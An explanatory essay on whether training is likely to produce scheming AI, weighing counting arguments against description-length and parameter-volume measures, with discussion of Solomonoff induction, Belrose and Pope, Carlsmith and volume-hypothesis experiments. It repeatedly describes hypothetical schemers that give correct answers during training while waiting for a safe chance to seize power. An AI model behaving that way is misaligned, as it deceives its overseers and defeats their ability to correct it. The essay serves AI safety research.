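But the weights can't depend on how many goals we happened to list. If we gave each goal 25% only because our list had four entries, we would be counting again. Two main proposals avoid this. One weights a goal by the length of its description, and the other by the number of parameter settings that would give a neural network that goal.

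### Weights from the length of a description

Suppose we write each goal as a string of bits, and a goal that needs *n* bits gets a weight of 2^-*n*. A goal of 10 bits weighs 1/1,024, and a goal of 20 bits weighs about a millionth. These are the probabilities of producing each description by tossing a fair coin for every bit. (For the weights to add up to no more than 1, no complete description can be the beginning of another.)

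If it takes 10 bits to specify "paperclips" and another 10 to specify the colour, size and so on, there are 2^10 = 1,024 variants of 20 bits each. Their total weight is 1,024 × 2^-20 = 2^-10, the same as that of the single 10-bit goal.

Weighting goals doesn't remove every effect of dividing them finely. In the earlier example of ten yes-or-no questions, training ruled out one answer to six of them for non-schemers but not for schemers, which multiplied the ratio of schemer to non-schemer goals by about 64. If each answer takes one bit to state, the factor is still 64 after weighting. But many of the questions we could add are about odd exceptions, such as ignoring coins during an eclipse, and it takes longer to state an exception than to leave it out. Suppose each exception gets 1/32 of the weight and its absence gets 31/32. If training rules out six exceptions for non-schemers, they keep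 (31/32)^6, or 83%, of their weight, and the ratio rises by a factor of only about 1.2. If each new exception takes one bit more than the last, starting at 5 bits, all of them together can remove at most 1/32 + 1/64 + ... = 1/16 of the weight, however many we add.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a weighting of this kind in 1964 to predict the next item in any sequence. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains that it uses computer programs as descriptions. Solomonoff's method adds up the weights of all the programs that produce a sequence, so a sequence gets more weight if its programs are short or if it has many of them.

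Those two advantages are closely connected. An appendix to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives the standard theorem that a string's total weight is within a constant factor of the weight of its shortest program alone. A string with 1,024 different 20-bit programs must therefore have a program of 10 bits, give or take a constant. So if a goal has many equivalent descriptions, such as "twelve coins" and "a dozen coins", listing them all changes its weight by at most that constant factor.

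### Coins, caples and the choice of language

The length of a description depends on the language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two general-purpose programming languages, there is a constant *c* such that the shortest descriptions of the same thing in the two languages never differ in length by more than *c* bits. The constant depends on the languages but not on the thing described.

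The reason is that we can write an interpreter, a program in one language that runs programs written in the other. Putting the interpreter in front of any program translates it, at a fixed cost in bits. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses Lisp and Python as an example, and notes that the constant may be large but hardly matters for long enough strings. (The theorem excludes languages that force programs to be wastefully long.)

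Goals may be too short for the theorem to help. Adding *c* bits to a description divides its weight by 2^*c*, so a constant of 100 bits allows a goal's weight to change by a factor of about 10^30. Even a small constant is enough to bring back grue-like goals. Suppose "coins" takes 3 bits in one language and "caples" (coins before step T, staples afterwards) takes 8, so coins weigh 2^5 = 32 times as much as caples. In a language that has a short word for caples but has to define coins, the lengths could be swapped, and caples would weigh 32 times as much as coins. The theorem allows this whenever *c* is at least 5, because neither length changes by more than 5 bits.

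Neth makes the same point with Python. A program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever. But on what he calls a "gruesome" machine, with different basic operations, the second program is shorter. Someone who wants to use simplicity to rule out the gruesome predictions needs a reason to prefer the ordinary machine, and the theory of description length doesn't supply one.

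*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) treats grue as a less serious problem, a "small-*n* effect" that matters less and less as learning problems become more complicated. A speaker of the grue language can define green and blue once and then use the short words, so a long theory that mentions green a thousand times is only slightly longer in that language. This is right about long theories in general, but *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to give any particular string a very short program, however long the string is. The method is to add a rule to an ordinary language that one very short program produces that string. Someone could make a schemer's goal look simple in the same way.

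Defenders of Solomonoff's method usually reply that the choice of language matters less and less as evidence accumulates. Each grue-like hypothesis departs from the ordinary one on some date, after which the evidence refutes it. A language can give short names to only a limited number of dates, so the ordinary hypothesis eventually outweighs its grue-like rivals. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that we needn't wait for this to happen. If we put a large body of existing knowledge, perhaps all of science, before the data, the sequence is already long enough that the choice of language hardly affects the predictions.

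Neither reply helps much with goals that training can't separate. If coins and caples fit every training episode equally well, more episodes of the same kind leave the ratio between them at 32 to 1, or 1 to 32. For schemers, the case that would separate the goals may be the first safe chance to seize power, which never comes up in training. An AI's existing knowledge may help more, because an AI trained on a lot of human writing will probably have a short internal code for coins and none for caples. But that is a claim about one AI's concepts and doesn't show that coins are simpler in general.

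Solomonoff's weighting also can't be computed exactly. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) explains why any universal method has this problem, using a simple version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any prediction method that a computer can run, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the method gives a probability of at most 50%. A simple program can produce this sequence, but the method will never learn to predict it. So no computable method can learn every computable pattern. Computable approximations to Solomonoff's weighting exist, but they lose its guarantee of eventual agreement. Neth shows that approximations based on different machines may never agree, however much evidence they receive.

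Belrose and Pope object to simplicity arguments for scheming on different grounds. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they note that a short description implies a high probability if the language is efficient, meaning that it gives short codes to likely hypotheses. But then "simple" just means "likely", and we have to know what training tends to produce before we can tell which goals are simple. This seems right, so a description-length weighting is informative only if we can independently find out the language that training uses.

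### Are counting and simplicity the same argument?

In the discussion of that essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that the counting and simplicity perspectives are "two sides of the same coin". From the counting perspective, the list that begins "The goal is AARDVARK", "The goal is ABACUS" is much longer than the list containing only "The goal is HELPFULNESS". From the simplicity perspective, "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness", and stray bits in the computer's memory can supply the missing word.

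Counting the sentences and comparing their lengths give the same result. Suppose "The goal is" takes 50 bits and the missing word takes 20. Each of the 2^20 possible sentences then weighs 2^-70, and together they weigh 2^-50, the same as the unfinished sentence. Helpfulness gets about a millionth of this weight, whether we calculate it from being one of 2^20 equally weighted sentences or from being 20 bits longer than the unfinished one.

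Zack M. Davis, who had found Belrose and Pope's central point important, asked what counting adds if we are weighing goals by simplicity. Counting works for lottery tickets only because every ticket has the same chance of winning. His example was a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible guess about the bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the coin lands heads about 60% of the time. Another participant replied that counting still works if we multiply the number of possibilities by their relative probability, and that every such argument needs a measure anyway. Davis thought it confusing to call any correct argument about probability a counting argument.

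Davis is right that the number of goals is not extra evidence once we have their weights. But we still have to add the weights up. Suppose wanting coins on the episode takes 10 bits to specify, and there are 100,000 schemer goals of 20 bits each. The non-schemer goal weighs about a thousand times as much as any one schemer goal, so it is the best single guess. But the schemer goals together weigh about 98 times as much as it does. A preference for simple goals is therefore compatible with a high probability of scheming, though it doesn't guarantee one.

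Davis had also suggested that training should favour the simplest goal that fits the training data. Byrnes answered that almost any goal fits the data if the AI schemes, since even an AI that wanted as much blackness as possible would have a reason to give the right answers during training. He also pointed out that Solomonoff's weighting does not depend on how long a program takes to run, whereas a real AI has limited time. Keeping track of both the truth and a cover story takes extra computation, so a weighting that gave slower programs less weight would count against schemers, though Byrnes thought the effect might be tiny. Davis replied that he had been assuming something closer to a weighting that includes running time. For example, if a weight halves with every extra bit and with every doubling of the running time, a schemer whose goal is 3 bits shorter than a saint's starts with 8 times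 the saint's weight. If the schemer also takes 16 times as long to run, it ends up with half the saint's weight.

### What counting functions gets wrong

Belrose and Pope's example of the network that learned addition is a good test of these weightings because we know the result. A function here is one of the 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign an answer to every possible problem. If all the functions that fit the 992 training problems were equally likely, the network would almost certainly have failed on new ones. Belrose and Pope also report that wider networks usually do better than narrower ones, whereas equal weighting implies they should do worse, because they can represent more functions.

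Weighting functions by description length gives the right prediction. Writing out a typical function takes about 179 megabytes, whereas a short program can add any two numbers.

A network could also fail more simply, by giving the right answers to the 992 training problems and answering 0 to everything else. Belrose and Pope use networks like this to parody the simplicity argument for scheming. In the parody, training should prefer a network that overfits because it can do something very simple outside the training set. But such a network has to recognise the training problems. If the problems are a random sample, identifying them takes about 18,000 bits, which a program for addition doesn't need. A schemer wouldn't need such a list either, because it works out in each situation what will earn reward. So this parody seems weaker than the one about counting functions.

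Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, though ordinary training rarely finds them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found such functions by rewarding networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks classified the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Belrose and Pope cite this work to rule out the explanation that real networks generalise well because they can't represent such functions.

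### Many settings for one function

As Carlsmith notes, a network on a real computer has only finitely many parameter settings, so we can weigh a function, or a goal, by the share of settings that produce it. These weights automatically add up correctly. If some settings produce an AI that wants red paperclips and others produce one that wants blue paperclips, the weight of "paperclips of either colour" is the sum of the two shares.

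A million parameters of 16 bits each have 2^16,000,000 settings, or about 10^4,816,480. This is far fewer than the number of functions in the addition example, which is about 10^430,100,828, so a network of that size can't represent more than a minute fraction of them. The functions that it can represent also get very unequal shares, because many settings compute the same function:

- Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the output. A layer of 64 neurons has about 10^89 possible orders.
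- In many networks, doubling the signals into a neuron and halving the signals out of it leaves the output unchanged.
- Some parameters have no effect on the task. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found several pixel positions that no image in a set of handwritten digits used, so the parameters attached to those pixels could take any value.

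A toy network with ten on-off parameters shows why simple functions tend to get more settings. If a function requires particular values for only three parameters, the other seven are free, so 2^7 = 128 of the 1,024 settings compute it. If it requires particular values for all ten, only one setting computes it. In general, a function that fixes *k* parameters is computed by a 2^-*k* share of the settings, the same share a *k*-bit description would give it. Real networks are much less tidy, but the network is still in effect the description language, and the developers have already chosen it. Whether caples take more parameters than coins is then a fact about the network and doesn't depend on the words philosophers use to describe them.

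This also affects Hubinger's count of one possible Christ, several Luthers and a great many Pascals. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that "only one Christ" is plainly false of parameter settings, because of redundancies like the ones above, though he thought Hubinger's argument might be recoverable in some form. If every kind of AI uses the same layer of 64 distinct neurons, reordering them multiplies the numbers of Christs, Luthers and Pascals by the same 10^89, so the proportions stay the same. Unused parameters can change the proportions, because an AI that needs fewer parameters to encode its goal leaves more of them free.

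Greenblatt suggested a different reason why long-range goals might get a large share. To do well, a network may have to make many predictions about the distant future, but it needs only one quantity that tracks reward almost perfectly. If an AI's goal were a random combination of the quantities its network computes, the goal would be far more likely to depend mostly on long-run outcomes than on reward. He acknowledged that the right measure is hard to know. Training also doesn't attach goals to quantities at random, and the quantity that tracks reward may be much easier for training to find.

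### Does training sample by volume?

Counting parameter settings predicts what training will produce only if training finds large regions of settings more often than small ones. Researchers usually treat parameters as continuous, so they call the size of a region its volume. In one common version of the volume hypothesis, networks generalise well because the settings that generalise well take up far more volume than the other settings that fit the training data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains that if one region is twice as wide as another along each of *N* parameters, its volume is 2^*N* times as large. But a kind of solution that occurs only in small regions can still have a large total volume if there are enough of those regions.

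Early evidence came from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard form of gradient descent.) For each experiment, they typically trained between 10,000 and a million small networks and recorded how often each function (a way of labelling the test examples) appeared. They then estimated how often the same functions would appear if they chose parameters at random and kept only the networks that fitted the training data. The two sets of frequencies were very similar, although the probabilities from random sampling varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. They concluded that the way parameters map to functions is the main reason networks generalise, and that differences due to the training method are secondary.

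Later results are more mixed. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared gradient descent with random sampling on very small training sets and found that making networks wider helped only gradient descent. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved a similar result for a simplified kind of network, in which random sampling eventually does no better than ignoring the training data as the network gets wider. They also proved that, for one version of the model, random sampling becomes perfect as the network gets deeper.

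Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of training data explained much of the disagreement. They studied networks with roughly 76,000 to 152,000 parameters, where each parameter could take only two values. Random sampling would take far too long to find a network that fits hundreds of examples, so they used a random walk that steers away from results it has already reached often. This let them estimate how many parameter settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The results for their basic network on a set of handwritten digits were as follows.

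| Training examples | Test accuracy, random sampling | Test accuracy, gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap shrank in most of their other comparisons too. Pakman and colleagues warn that their networks differ from ordinary ones and that they weren't trying to model large-scale training, so we can't assume the gap would disappear for large AIs, even though those train on vastly more data. With a gap of 13.5 points, gradient descent was still finding untypical settings. Even a perfect match in accuracy wouldn't show that training samples goals by volume, because two networks can have the same test accuracy but different goals.

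### Measuring the region around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose developed a way to estimate volume for larger networks. Nora Belrose also co-wrote the essay against counting arguments. They start from a trained network and change its parameters in a random direction until its behaviour differs from the original by more than a small threshold. They repeat this in many directions to estimate the size of the region in which the network behaves much as before. They weight the region by the probability distribution of the network's initial parameters, partly because some regions would otherwise have infinite volume.

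For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that the probability of landing in this region by chance is about 1 in 10^360,000,000, which corresponds to a description length of about 1.2 billion bits. As they expected, the region shrank as the model learned more during training. A poisoned image classifier also ended up in a smaller region than a normal one, which fits the idea that training is less likely to produce such networks because they take up less volume.

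Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. The simplest version of their method usually underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude, because a few rare directions contribute nearly all of it. Their improved version reduces this error by an unknown amount. They think training probably doesn't sample individual settings exactly in proportion to their volume and how well they fit the data. They find it more plausible that the chance of training ending in a given region is proportional to the region's volume.

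Scherlis and Belrose hope such estimates might one day help to detect scheming. To test the counting argument, though, researchers would need to know the total volume of all the schemers that earn high reward and of all the non-schemers. The method measures only the region around one network they already have. They would also have to sort the settings into schemers and non-schemers, which volume alone can't do. For Pythia, Scherlis and Belrose compared behaviour on 20 passages of text. A schemer and a training saint with similar parameters might behave alike on all 20 and so fall in the same region. Adding a passage in which the AI could safely seize power might separate them, so the result depends on which situations the researchers include.

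Still, this sorting is easier than counting goals. Researchers would have to decide whether an AI that wants coins until one step after the episode ends is a schemer, but not whether it has the same goal as an AI that wants coins until two steps after.

### A lead of a hundred bits

In Carlsmith's made-up example, there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal. If all the goals have equal weight, this gives schemers a 100-bit advantage, one bit for each factor of two. With 110 bits of selection against schemers, a non-schemer would be 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely as a schemer.

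If we weight goals by description length, the lead may be much smaller. The weights of all possible goals add up to at most 1, so if a non-schemer's goal takes *n* bits to specify, the schemers' goals can't outweigh it by more than 2^*n* to 1. Suppose an AI already has a million concepts, one of which is whatever its training rewards. Picking out that concept takes about 20 bits, so schemers' goals can lead by at most about 20 bits. A lead of 100 bits is possible only if the non-schemer's goal takes at least 100 bits to specify, perhaps because the AI has no matching concept and has to build one.

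Training can easily supply more selection than this, but it may not be selection against schemers. In the addition example, getting all 992 problems right rules out all but one in 19,999^992 functions, which is about 14,000 bits of selection. All of that selection is against networks that get those problems wrong. A schemer and a saint that give the same answers and earn the same reward would both survive, so the ratio of schemers to saints wouldn't change. However many steps a training run has, we can't assume that even 100 of them favour saints over schemers.

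Any selection against schemers has to act on some other difference between them and saints. Carlsmith suggests that a property such as simplicity or speed could matter either because it helps a model earn more reward, or because training might prefer it even among models that earn the same reward. A simpler goal could help a schemer earn more reward by freeing up parameters. But saving 20 bits frees little more than one 16-bit parameter, which would hardly matter in a network with a trillion of them. The extra planning a schemer has to do could well outweigh that benefit, and Carlsmith regards this as a key source of hope. However, if an AI already reasons at length about every task, a little more planning may make almost no difference.
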